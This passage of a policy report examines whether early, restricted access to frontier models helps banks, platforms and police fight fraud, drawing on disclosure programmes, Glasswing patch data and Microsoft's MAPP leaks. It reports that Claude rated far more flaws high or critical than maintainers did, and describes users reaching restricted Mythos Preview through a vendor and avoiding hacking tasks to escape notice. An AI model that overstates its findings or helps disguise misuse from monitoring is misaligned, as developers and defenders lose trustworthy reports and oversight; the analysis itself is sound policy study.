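| Catches 80%, flags 0.5% of honest payments | 800 | 4,995 | 13.8% |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of honest payments | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

If a better model halves the false alarms, the bank's staff have 4,995 fewer payments to check, but 86 per cent of the alerts are still wrong. For half of the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to flag only about 0.08 per cent of honest payments, a twelfth of the original rate.

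Which improvement is worth more depends on what a false alarm costs. If every fraud cost £2,300, the British average for authorised fraud, catching 100 more would save up to £230,000. Avoiding 4,995 false alarms would be worth the same if each cost the bank about £46 in staff time and lost business. A bank that only sends an automatic warning would prefer the detector that catches more fraud, but a bank that telephones each customer might well prefer the one with fewer false alarms.

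Illicit transactions can be rarer in practice than in the example. In Hertha's artificial data, which the team designed to be realistic, only 0.04 per cent of transactions were illicit. At that rate, about 3 per cent of alerts from the first detector in the table would be correct. The project's report cites estimates that up to 95 per cent of alerts in many banks' existing systems are false.

It seems sensible to screen all million payments with a cheap specialised model and use an expensive language model to review only the 10,790 alerts. If each alert took 2,000 tokens to describe, the review would cost about $540 at Mythos Preview's price, not counting the model's answers. But the language model needs information that the first model didn't have. If it gets the same payment record, it will probably repeat many of the same mistakes. With the customer's messages or the history of the receiving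 account, it could clear many legitimate payments that looked odd only in the payment record.

The same problem limits automatic detection of cloned voices. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* was 94.5 per cent accurate, far better than the human listeners. But if one call in 1,000 used a cloned voice, and the detector made errors equally often on real and fake speech, fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. A phone company could not cut off calls based on these alerts, though it might warn the person who answers.

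### Platforms

Online platforms see the messages and profiles that come before a payment, so they seem to have the most to gain from models that understand language. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance scam conversations and ran every message through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the filters correctly identified any of the scams. Meta's filter had flagged 97.6 per cent of fake tax demands, which contain obvious threats, but romance scammers send friendly messages, such as questions about someone's day. The researchers recommend models that follow a whole conversation and look for signs such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

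*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) compared several open and proprietary models and found that larger ones were generally better at recognising scams. Five models detected more than 90 per cent of the scams, but at least 31 per cent of what any model flagged was not a scam. The largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, performed about as well as the proprietary ones, so a platform could have had most of the benefit without needing a developer to grant it access. The models tested are old by late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

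A case from July 2026 shows how platforms catch an organised network. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around the border city of Poipet. The people behind them ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, create false profiles, and forge passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it for office work, such as recording workers' debts and fines, and to write job advertisements that suggested human trafficking.

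OpenAI began its investigation after WhatsApp gave it a lead. It then banned the accounts, passed further signals to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. The group may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. Its members wrote of victims who had each lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. Nobody knows the total loss, or how much the bans prevented.

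Shared information helped in this case. OpenAI had its own strongest models and could examine what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which is more access than any outside defender has, but it still started from another company's tip.

A stronger model could still help once a platform has a lead. An investigator who knows of one suspicious account could have the model search thousands of others for similar wording, images or working hours. But this depends more on the platform's own records than on the strength of the model.

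### Police

Police fraud units have few people to read a great deal of text. If officers raided the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues describe, they might seize the phones of some 260 workers, many with dozens of conversations in progress. The scammers write in languages such as Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and Portuguese, often with a model's help. A model could translate the messages, pick out names, phone numbers and account details, and group the conversations by victim.

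The most urgent use would be to find people who are still sending money. Detectives could search the past week's conversations for victims who had agreed to a payment, then ask their banks to stop it. Mistakes would matter little here, because an officer can check a message before calling and a mistaken warning does no lasting harm. Officers could act on a translation that may not be good enough for a trial, because warning the victim is more urgent.

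A model could also help to trace money by matching account numbers from seized messages against bank records and drawing a chain of transfers for an investigator to check. The specialised models in Project Hertha are better suited to finding suspicious patterns among millions of payments, while a language model is better suited to the untidy documents of a single case. Neither kind of model can obtain the records, so if the money has gone to a foreign bank, detectives still have to wait for that country's authorities.

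Rules on evidence limit these uses more than model quality does. A court may want to know how the police selected a message, who checked the translation and whether anyone could repeat the process. Repeating it is difficult if the developer has since replaced the model. In Britain and the United States, prosecutors must also disclose material that could help the defence. Suppose 500 of 200,000 messages suggest that a worker was acting under threat, and a model finds 95 per cent of those 500. The 25 it misses could include the one showing that the accused was a trafficking victim. A model can therefore rank messages for reading, but a person still has to take responsibility for what the police leave out.

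Developers' terms add further limits. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, for example, bans phishing by government agencies, which could rule out some undercover work. A police force may also prefer to keep seized messages on its own machines and use an open-weight model there, even if it is weaker.

Police can also misuse stronger models. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose users planned influence campaigns, organised mass complaints against dissidents and drafted forged materials. The model refused some requests, and related work continued with other tools. A developer that relaxed its safeguards for every police force would have helped those users too. Even in a democracy, a tool that reads 200,000 private messages in an afternoon removes a practical limit on surveillance,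 since no force previously had enough staff to read so many. Strict rules on which cases police may use a model for, and logs that a court can inspect, would reduce this danger without requiring a weaker model.

### Fraud in developers' safety frameworks

A developer will hold back a model to give fraud defenders a head start only if it considers the model's skill at fraud a reason to do so. Developers give such reasons in safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Fraud carries little weight in the frameworks of OpenAI, the developer that has published the most detail on scams.

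OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, largely written in 2023, tracked persuasion among other abilities. Its highest level for persuasion covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that the framework covers a specific class of severe harms and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to many of the dangers of persuasion, but argued that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking them.

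In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. However, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. It would take about 39 frauds the size of Arup's to reach $1 billion. Investment scams cost Americans several times that amount in 2025, but through tens of thousands of separate crimes. A single-incident threshold is likely to miss such harm, even if stolen savings count as property damage.

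Google at least measures its models' ability to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues developed their experiments partly for the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, under Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Their financial task could become a test for fraud, though it would need higher stakes and a comparison with earlier models. It would also need to cover several countries, because results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A developer could not rely on counting manipulative phrases, because the model's use of them did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

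Hacking skill has affected releases much more, as it did with Mythos Preview. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI then overhauled its safety controls, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a large training run was on hold at the time. A model that was exceptionally good at persuading people to hand over their savings, but ordinary at hacking, would not have raised that concern, so banks might learn of its abilities on the same day as scammers.

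## Whether defenders used earlier head starts

Advance notice of a model's abilities helps a bank only if the bank acts on it. Software companies have had similar notice for decades, because researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the software's maker before telling the public. Companies tend to fix their own code quickly once someone sets a deadline, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software often cannot keep up. There is much less evidence from fraud. In the closest case, OpenAI advised banks in 2024 to stop identifying customers by voice, and some were still doing so more than a year later.

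### Deadlines and patching speed

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. The researcher usually sets a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the details. If there is no fix, the team publishes anyway, but it allows up to 14 extra days if the maker has nearly finished. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the maker gets only seven days.

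Google's researchers adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting makers set their own timetable for fixing reported flaws. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws reported under the new policy by the deadline. Schoen (2022) reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

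These figures have no comparison group, and makers may have sped up for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence that publicity speeds up patching. It used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates disclosure, and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and found that makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw became public.

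This is a problem for privileged access with no end date. A bank that could use a restricted model indefinitely would have less reason to hurry, because it would have no deadline after which its weaknesses became public.

Project Zero also refuses by default to share its reports with other organisations that a flaw affects, because sharing with a chosen group has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It is now trying a more limited approach, in which it publicly names the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw but keeps the technical details private (Willis, 2025). Companies that build on the product then know that a fix is coming and can prepare to pass it on.

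### What happened to the flaws Glasswing found

Project Glasswing applied the same idea on a much larger scale in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*, Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI called it "a rare example of a capability reaching defenders meaningfully ahead of attackers" and said it would be a shame to squander it.

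The partners used the model, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, according to Anthropic, and several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

It is not publicly known how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own software quietly, so their fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public count. That count covers only open-source projects, which Anthropic scans with Mythos Preview and its other models. The May figures below come from Anthropic and the computer security project Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's latest count (2026).

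| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while the number reported grew by about 21 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

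The true share of patched flaws could be higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the project has a repair. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the flaws not yet patched, which were the majority.

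Anthropic accepts that the backlog is a problem. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Since then, it has sent many more reports without an independent check, some of them at maintainers' request. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had been sent this way. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 such reports, accepted six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

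The reported number of serious flaws is probably too high as well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the ratings come from Anthropic's records.

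Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It says maintainers have fixed only 217 flaws, a figure it takes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, but the dashboard shows 629. The ledger omits most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Cornelißen concludes that some of the critique holds up and some rests on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support.

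VulnCheck also suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to the company. But a successful head start would also produce a low figure, and low figures are normal. VulnCheck's own research found that, by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1 per cent of the flaws published that year.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details, which left outsiders to take its claims on trust. Outsiders still have to trust its claims about partners' own software. A head start for banks would be even harder to assess, since banks are reluctant to discuss their fraud controls.

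### Why Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws

Organisations that own their code have done much better than volunteers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it shipped 423 security fixes for flaws from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

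Mozilla was ready when Mythos Preview arrived. In February, Anthropic had sent it a set of flaws found with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. After fixing them, Mozilla's engineers built a system that told a model where to look, required a working test to prove each flaw, removed duplicates and sent the rest to the right people. They developed the system with Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, and later switched it to Mythos Preview, so they spent almost none of their head start building it. A bank that had already built a system to test its fraud controls with a public model could benefit from early access in the same way.

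The work still required more than 100 people to contribute code, and others to test fixes and manage releases. Mozilla partly credits its improved methods for the jump in flaws found, so the jump does not measure how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6.

Other evidence also suggests that owning the code matters more than having a restricted model. Anthropic's customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own code. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be far less serious than the flaws in the open-source count.

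Large software makers seem to have acted on a similar scale. Epoch AI, a research group, found that 21 major technology companies and software projects disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before Mythos Preview was announced. Makers normally disclose a flaw when a fix is ready, so the rise suggests that they fixed more flaws, though Epoch AI warns that greater interest in finding them may explain some of it.

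### What an accepted fix costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, explain why finding flaws more cheaply does not make fixing them much cheaper. They count four kinds of work towards the cost of an accepted fix, leaving out the separate job of assessing whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Generation is running the model to produce candidates, or suspected flaws. Validation is reproducing each candidate and discarding false or duplicate ones. Remediation is preparing a patch, tests and an explanation of the change. Triage is deciding what to fix first, reviewing the patch and releasing it. The cost of one accepted fix is then:

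**(generation + validation + remediation + triage) ÷ (candidates × share that are real)**

The best data here come from the earlier work on Firefox with Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them (19.6 per cent) as real security flaws. Nobody has published the cost of that campaign, so the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that generating the reports costs $10,000 and that experts cost $150 an hour. The experts spend one hour validating each report, eight hours fixing each real flaw and six on triage.

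| | Starting case | Generation costs 90% less | Twice as many reports are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Validation | $16,800 | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| Remediation | $26,400 | $26,400 | $52,800 |
| Triage | $19,800 | $19,800 | $39,600 |
| Total | $73,000 | $64,000 | $119,200 |
| Accepted fixes | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Cost per accepted fix | $3,318 | $2,909 | $2,709 |

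Cutting the cost of generation by 90 per cent lowers the cost of a fix by only 12 per cent, because people do most of the expensive work. Doubling the share of reports that are real lowers the cost of a fix by 18 per cent, because experts waste less time on false ones.

When candidates are cheaper to generate, the finder may also be tempted to produce more. If the team spent the original $10,000 on ten times as many candidates of the same quality, each fix would still cost $2,909, but the experts would need 4,200 hours instead of 420. A company could hire more experts, but volunteers with 420 hours to spare could still fix only about 22 flaws, and the rest would have to wait. Something like this seems to have happened in open-source software since April.

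The result depends on AI helping only with generation. If it also halved the hours needed for remediation and triage, the cost of a fix in the starting case would fall by 32 per cent, to $2,268. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. Pesoli and colleagues want whoever finds a flaw to pay for validation and remediation before contacting the maintainers, who would then receive a tested patch instead of a report of a suspected flaw. They recommend judging a programme by its accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They also warn that published campaigns may give too favourable a picture, because organisations rarely publicise failed ones.

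Banks have a similar problem when they investigate suspicious payments. A better model can make alerts cheaper to produce, but someone still has to call the customer. Unlike a software fix, stopping one payment doesn't prevent the next one.

Anthropic has responded to the backlog partly by shortening its deadlines. For reports received on or after 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of 90. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a pace with each project before sending it large batches of reports. Companies with paid engineers can probably meet the new deadlines, but volunteers who could not fix flaws within 90 days are unlikely to do so within 30.

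Banks have their own reasons for installing fixes slowly. Consultants at Deloitte, who sell advice on the problem, say that a change to one old system can disrupt others, so banks test it at length. The change must then pass approval committees and wait for a scheduled date. Changes to fraud controls often involve the same old systems and committees.

### Voice Engine and the banks that kept voice checks

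In late 2022, OpenAI finished the first version of Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. When it announced the model in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. The partners it named included an education company, an AI video company and a hospital group that used the model to help a patient who had lost her fluent speech. They promised not to imitate anyone without permission, and OpenAI added a hidden watermark to the audio.

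None of the named partners was a bank. OpenAI instead advised banks to phase out voice authentication, which identifies callers by the sound of their voices. Some banks ask the customer to repeat a phrase such as "my voice is my password" and compare it with a stored recording. A convincing clone can defeat this check without deceiving a person.

Restricting Voice Engine could not give the banks a lead over criminals, because similar tools were already public. ElevenLabs had released one in January 2023. A month later, the journalist Joseph Cox used it to get into his own Lloyds Bank account and see his balance and recent payments. He also had to enter his date of birth, which a criminal can often find. Banks had more than a year to read about the weakness before OpenAI gave its advice, and they could have tested their own systems for a few dollars.

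Some banks left the voice checks in place. In November 2024, a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at Santander and Halifax, two large British banks. In July 2025, 16 months after OpenAI's advice and 29 months after Cox's experiment, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorize large transfers.

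Altman did not name any institutions or say how many there were. He also has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded the company behind World, which offers proof of identity through eye scans. There appears to be no public count of the banks that had abandoned voice checks by then or have since, so it is unclear how common the checks still are in 2026.

Banks may have had sensible reasons to wait. A voice check is usually one of several security checks, and the alternatives are also imperfect. Criminals can buy the answers to security questions, and they persuade customers to read out the passcodes that banks send by text. The British banks said voice checks were safer than traditional security questions, which may be true even though a cloned voice can defeat them. Still, a bank could have kept the voice check for viewing a balance and required a stronger check before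 a transfer.

Voice Engine is therefore a poor test of privileged access, because the banks received a warning instead of a model and the abilities it concerned were not new. It can still fairly test whether banks act promptly when told about a weakness they can remove. Some did not, and a better model would not have changed that. Dropping voice checks also would not have protected a grandparent who sends money after a call in a grandson's cloned voice, because no bank verifies the voice on that call.

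### Early testers of detection tools

Developers have also given chosen testers early access to tools that detect AI-generated content. Google announced SynthID Detector in May 2025 and opened it to a group of early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. The tool checks uploaded images, audio, video or text for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to the output of its own models. It can show which parts of a file are most likely to contain the watermark.

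Google later put part of this ability into its Gemini app, first for images in November 2025 and then for video, so anyone could check a file. Google does not seem to have published what the early testers achieved or whether the tool stopped any fraud. Journalists and researchers were an odd choice of testers for fighting fraud, though a sensible one for tracing false news.

The tool would be of limited help to a bank in any case. Finding a watermark in a photograph sent to prove a customer's identity gives the bank good reason to reject it. But a photograph without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because many generators do not use SynthID and a criminal who knows about the watermark will choose one of those.

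OpenAI had a similar problem with an image detector it offered to research laboratories and journalism organisations in May 2024. In its own tests, the detector recognised about 98 per cent of images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 but flagged only 5 to 10 per cent of those from other companies' models. Early access to such a detector helps most against criminals who use that developer's models, and the developer can already find many of them by monitoring their accounts.

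### Which parts of fraud defence resemble a patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether the norms of software disclosure suit AI research. They argue that publishing a discovery helps attackers less if the attackers would soon have made it themselves or lack the skill to use it, and helps defenders more if they can develop an effective remedy and distribute it easily. Software flaws often allow such a remedy, because a maker can write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of computers. They warn against assuming the same for AI, which may be used to exploit weaknesses in social systems that have no simple technical remedy.

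Voice cloning shows how the conditions can differ within a single technology. Criminals need little skill to use a public cloning tool against either a bank or a grandparent, and the developer can give advance notice of both attacks. The bank can remove its weakness by switching off its automated voice check for every customer. No one can do the same for grandparents, whose best protection might be a family password that each of millions of families would have to choose and then remember during a frightening call.

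Some fraud defences come close to a patch. In July 2024, Singapore's financial regulator and banking association announced that the major retail banks would stop using one-time passcodes within three months for account logins by customers who had a digital token on their phones. Scammers had been tricking customers into revealing the passcodes, and customers with a token would no longer have a login passcode to reveal. This change resembles coordinated disclosure more closely than OpenAI's advice does, because the banks had a deadline for removing a specific weakness and could remove it themselves.

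A call-back rule for large transfers works similarly, since it applies however convincing the video call was. Phone networks can block calls from abroad that display a local bank's number. Each of these measures removes an opportunity for fraud without relying on the victim to recognise a fake. They are less complete than a software patch, because a fraudster who cannot use the bank's number can call from another and give an excuse for the change.

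An ordinary software patch can also prevent deception. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, which secures connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website, then shown customers a fake site that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed it, which is good evidence that a cybersecurity head start can remove a tool fraudsters might have used. But most scammers do not need a forged certificate, because they can register an address that differs from the bank's by one letter and get a valid certificate for it.

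Where a fraud control does have an owner, a developer could copy more of the disclosure process. Before releasing a voice model, it could test the model against a bank's telephone checks with the bank's consent, report any failure privately and set a deadline for the repair. Publishing the failure at the deadline would be riskier than publishing a software flaw. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws gives attackers little help, because turning one into a working attack takes considerable skill, but anyone with a cheap voice-cloning tool could use a list of banks whose voice checks had failed. The developer could instead tell the bank's regulator about the failure at the start and leave the regulator to enforce the deadline.

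## How access leaks and how long a lead lasts

A bank that acts on an early warning still has to finish responding before criminals get the same ability. They may get it from a member of the access programme, use the restricted model without permission, or wait until another developer releases an equally capable model. Most of the evidence on how soon this happens comes from software security, where Microsoft has given selected companies a head start since 2008.

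### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft fixes flaws in its products on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers study each update to work out what it repaired, then attack computers whose owners have not installed it. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft gives member security companies technical details of the flaws before each update, and sometimes proof-of-concept code that shows how to trigger a flaw. Members can then prepare antivirus software and similar products to block attacks as soon as the update comes out. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not make or sell tools for attacking networks.

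One member broke that agreement in 2012. In March, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer remotely, and proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that the researcher who had discovered the flaw recognised the code as his own. He had given it to the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and passes them to the software's maker. The initiative denied leaking it, and the published version contained markers from Microsoft's security team. Microsoft concluded that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had leaked the code, and expelled the company. This was the first known breach of the programme, and Microsoft tightened its controls afterwards. The fix was already available when the code appeared, so customers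 could protect themselves.

Microsoft reportedly suspected a more damaging leak in 2021, when hackers used flaws in Exchange, its email server software, to break into tens of thousands of organisations. It suspected at least two Chinese members, according to Windows Central (2025).

The best-documented case began in May 2025, when a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking competition in Berlin for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July. Business Day's *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (2025) reports that the company notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, the day before customers could install the fix. The fix was incomplete, and Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Microsoft issued an emergency update on 20 July.

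By then, attackers had broken into government agencies, universities and energy companies. They had hijacked over 400 servers, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. A scan described in Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) confirmed 396 hijacked systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries, with 30 per cent of the infections in government. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of which it described as state actors. The Chinese government denied involvement.

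Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thinks somebody in MAPP most likely used the notices to build the attack. The timing supports this, since the hackers struck on 7 July, the day before the update came out, and so cannot have worked backwards from it. But they may have discovered the flaws themselves. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable, who noted that another researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini. The hackers could have used a public model in the same way, in which case stricter secrecy would not have stopped them.

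Microsoft investigated but does not appear to have confirmed a leak or named a culprit. It changed the rules in the month of the attacks, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported. The new limits apply to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the decision appears to confirm that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. The decision is weak evidence of this, because Microsoft would have reason to restrict members who are legally required to pass information on even if it could not tell whether anyone had leaked.

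Under its current rules, Microsoft gives these members only general information, six hours before an update, and no proof-of-concept code. Other new members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones with a good record get five days. In 2025, the earliest notices went out two weeks ahead, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Microsoft does not publish the timing for a small group of highly trusted partners who join by invitation, so they may still get that much notice. Microsoft still lists the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu as partners.

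There may have been more leaks than the one confirmed and two suspected in about 200 monthly updates. Microsoft could identify the 2012 leak because somebody posted the code publicly with its markers still inside. A member who quietly passed the details to one group of hackers would leave much less evidence.

A bank in a model access programme could not leak the model itself, because the model would run on the developer's servers. But an employee could share a login or the model's outputs. The most sensitive material would probably be test results, such as which cloned voices passed the bank's telephone check or which story persuaded the most volunteers to transfer money. A persuasive story could remain useful to criminals for years, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value to them once customers install the fix. A developer that tested many banks should therefore tell each one only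 about its own failures. It could also copy Microsoft's graded notices by sending most banks a general warning and giving working examples to the few that need them to build a defence.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview without authorization on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They reached the model through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later and reported that they had used the model regularly since. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

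The unauthorized users did no reported harm. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes simple, harmless tasks and no cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group reportedly avoided hacking so that Anthropic would not notice it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation, so the full length of the access is unknown.

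David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that he estimated thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that each new member made a leak more likely. He also said that China must already have broken in, which is a guess. But he is right that adding members raises the risk, and this counts against large programmes. In this case, though, the weak point was a supplier and not one of the chosen defenders, so stricter vetting of the defenders would not have helped.

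A public release ends a head start in a way that a handful of intruders does not. The developer can close the route the intruders used, and until then they have to be careful. Being careful would barely hinder a scammer, though. Anthropic has good reason to watch for attempts to write attack code, so the group avoided them. A romance scammer would ask for friendly messages, which look as harmless as the tasks the group chose. A developer that gave banks an unusually persuasive model would need to check whether each account's use matched its stated purpose. For example, it could question why an account registered for testing payment checks had spent three weeks sending romantic messages to one person.

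### How far open-weight models trail

Even if nobody leaks anything, defenders lose their advantage when criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most useful to criminals because the developer cannot monitor users or turn them away. People usually publish versions without safeguards within days of a release, according to the consulting firm BCG. The developer also cannot recall a released model. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that copies can stay on private machines, where nobody can monitor them.

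Estimates of the lag have been getting shorter. Ee and Kraprayoon put it at about eight months based on past trends, and BCG at six to 12 months. Anthropic's June forecast, repeated in SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, was also six to 12 months, but it covered all rival models, not only open-weight ones. By August, AISI had measured the best open-weight models at four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

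Some writers think the gap has already closed. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had caught up, so there was little point in arguing about restrictions on Mythos. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks of the launch two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results from older open-weight models on the same software. But it is easier to find a flaw in a program once someone has announced that there is one. Aisle also sells security products, and its chief operating officer, Jaya Baloo, campaigns against restrictions. AISI has no product to sell, so its figure of four to seven months is probably the better guide.

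The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticises the assumption that it is constant and predicts that the best open-weight models will fall further behind in overall ability. Governments may also widen the gap. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the United States seemed ready to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and Beijing was considering AI export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Such measures might delay the next model, but criminals would still have the ones they have already downloaded.

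Rivals can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This takes many answers, so limiting the stronger model to 50 organisations makes distillation harder. Once its developer sells a version to the public, anyone with enough accounts can start collecting answers.

These estimates concern hacking or general ability, and the lag for fraud may be quite different. Small open-weight models are already good enough for much of today's fraud, since staff at the German university clicked on phishing emails written by such models. Voice cloning is the only fraud tool for which the lag is fairly clear, and it was short. ElevenLabs released its public tool so soon after OpenAI finished Voice Engine that even an immediate warning would have given banks a few months at most.

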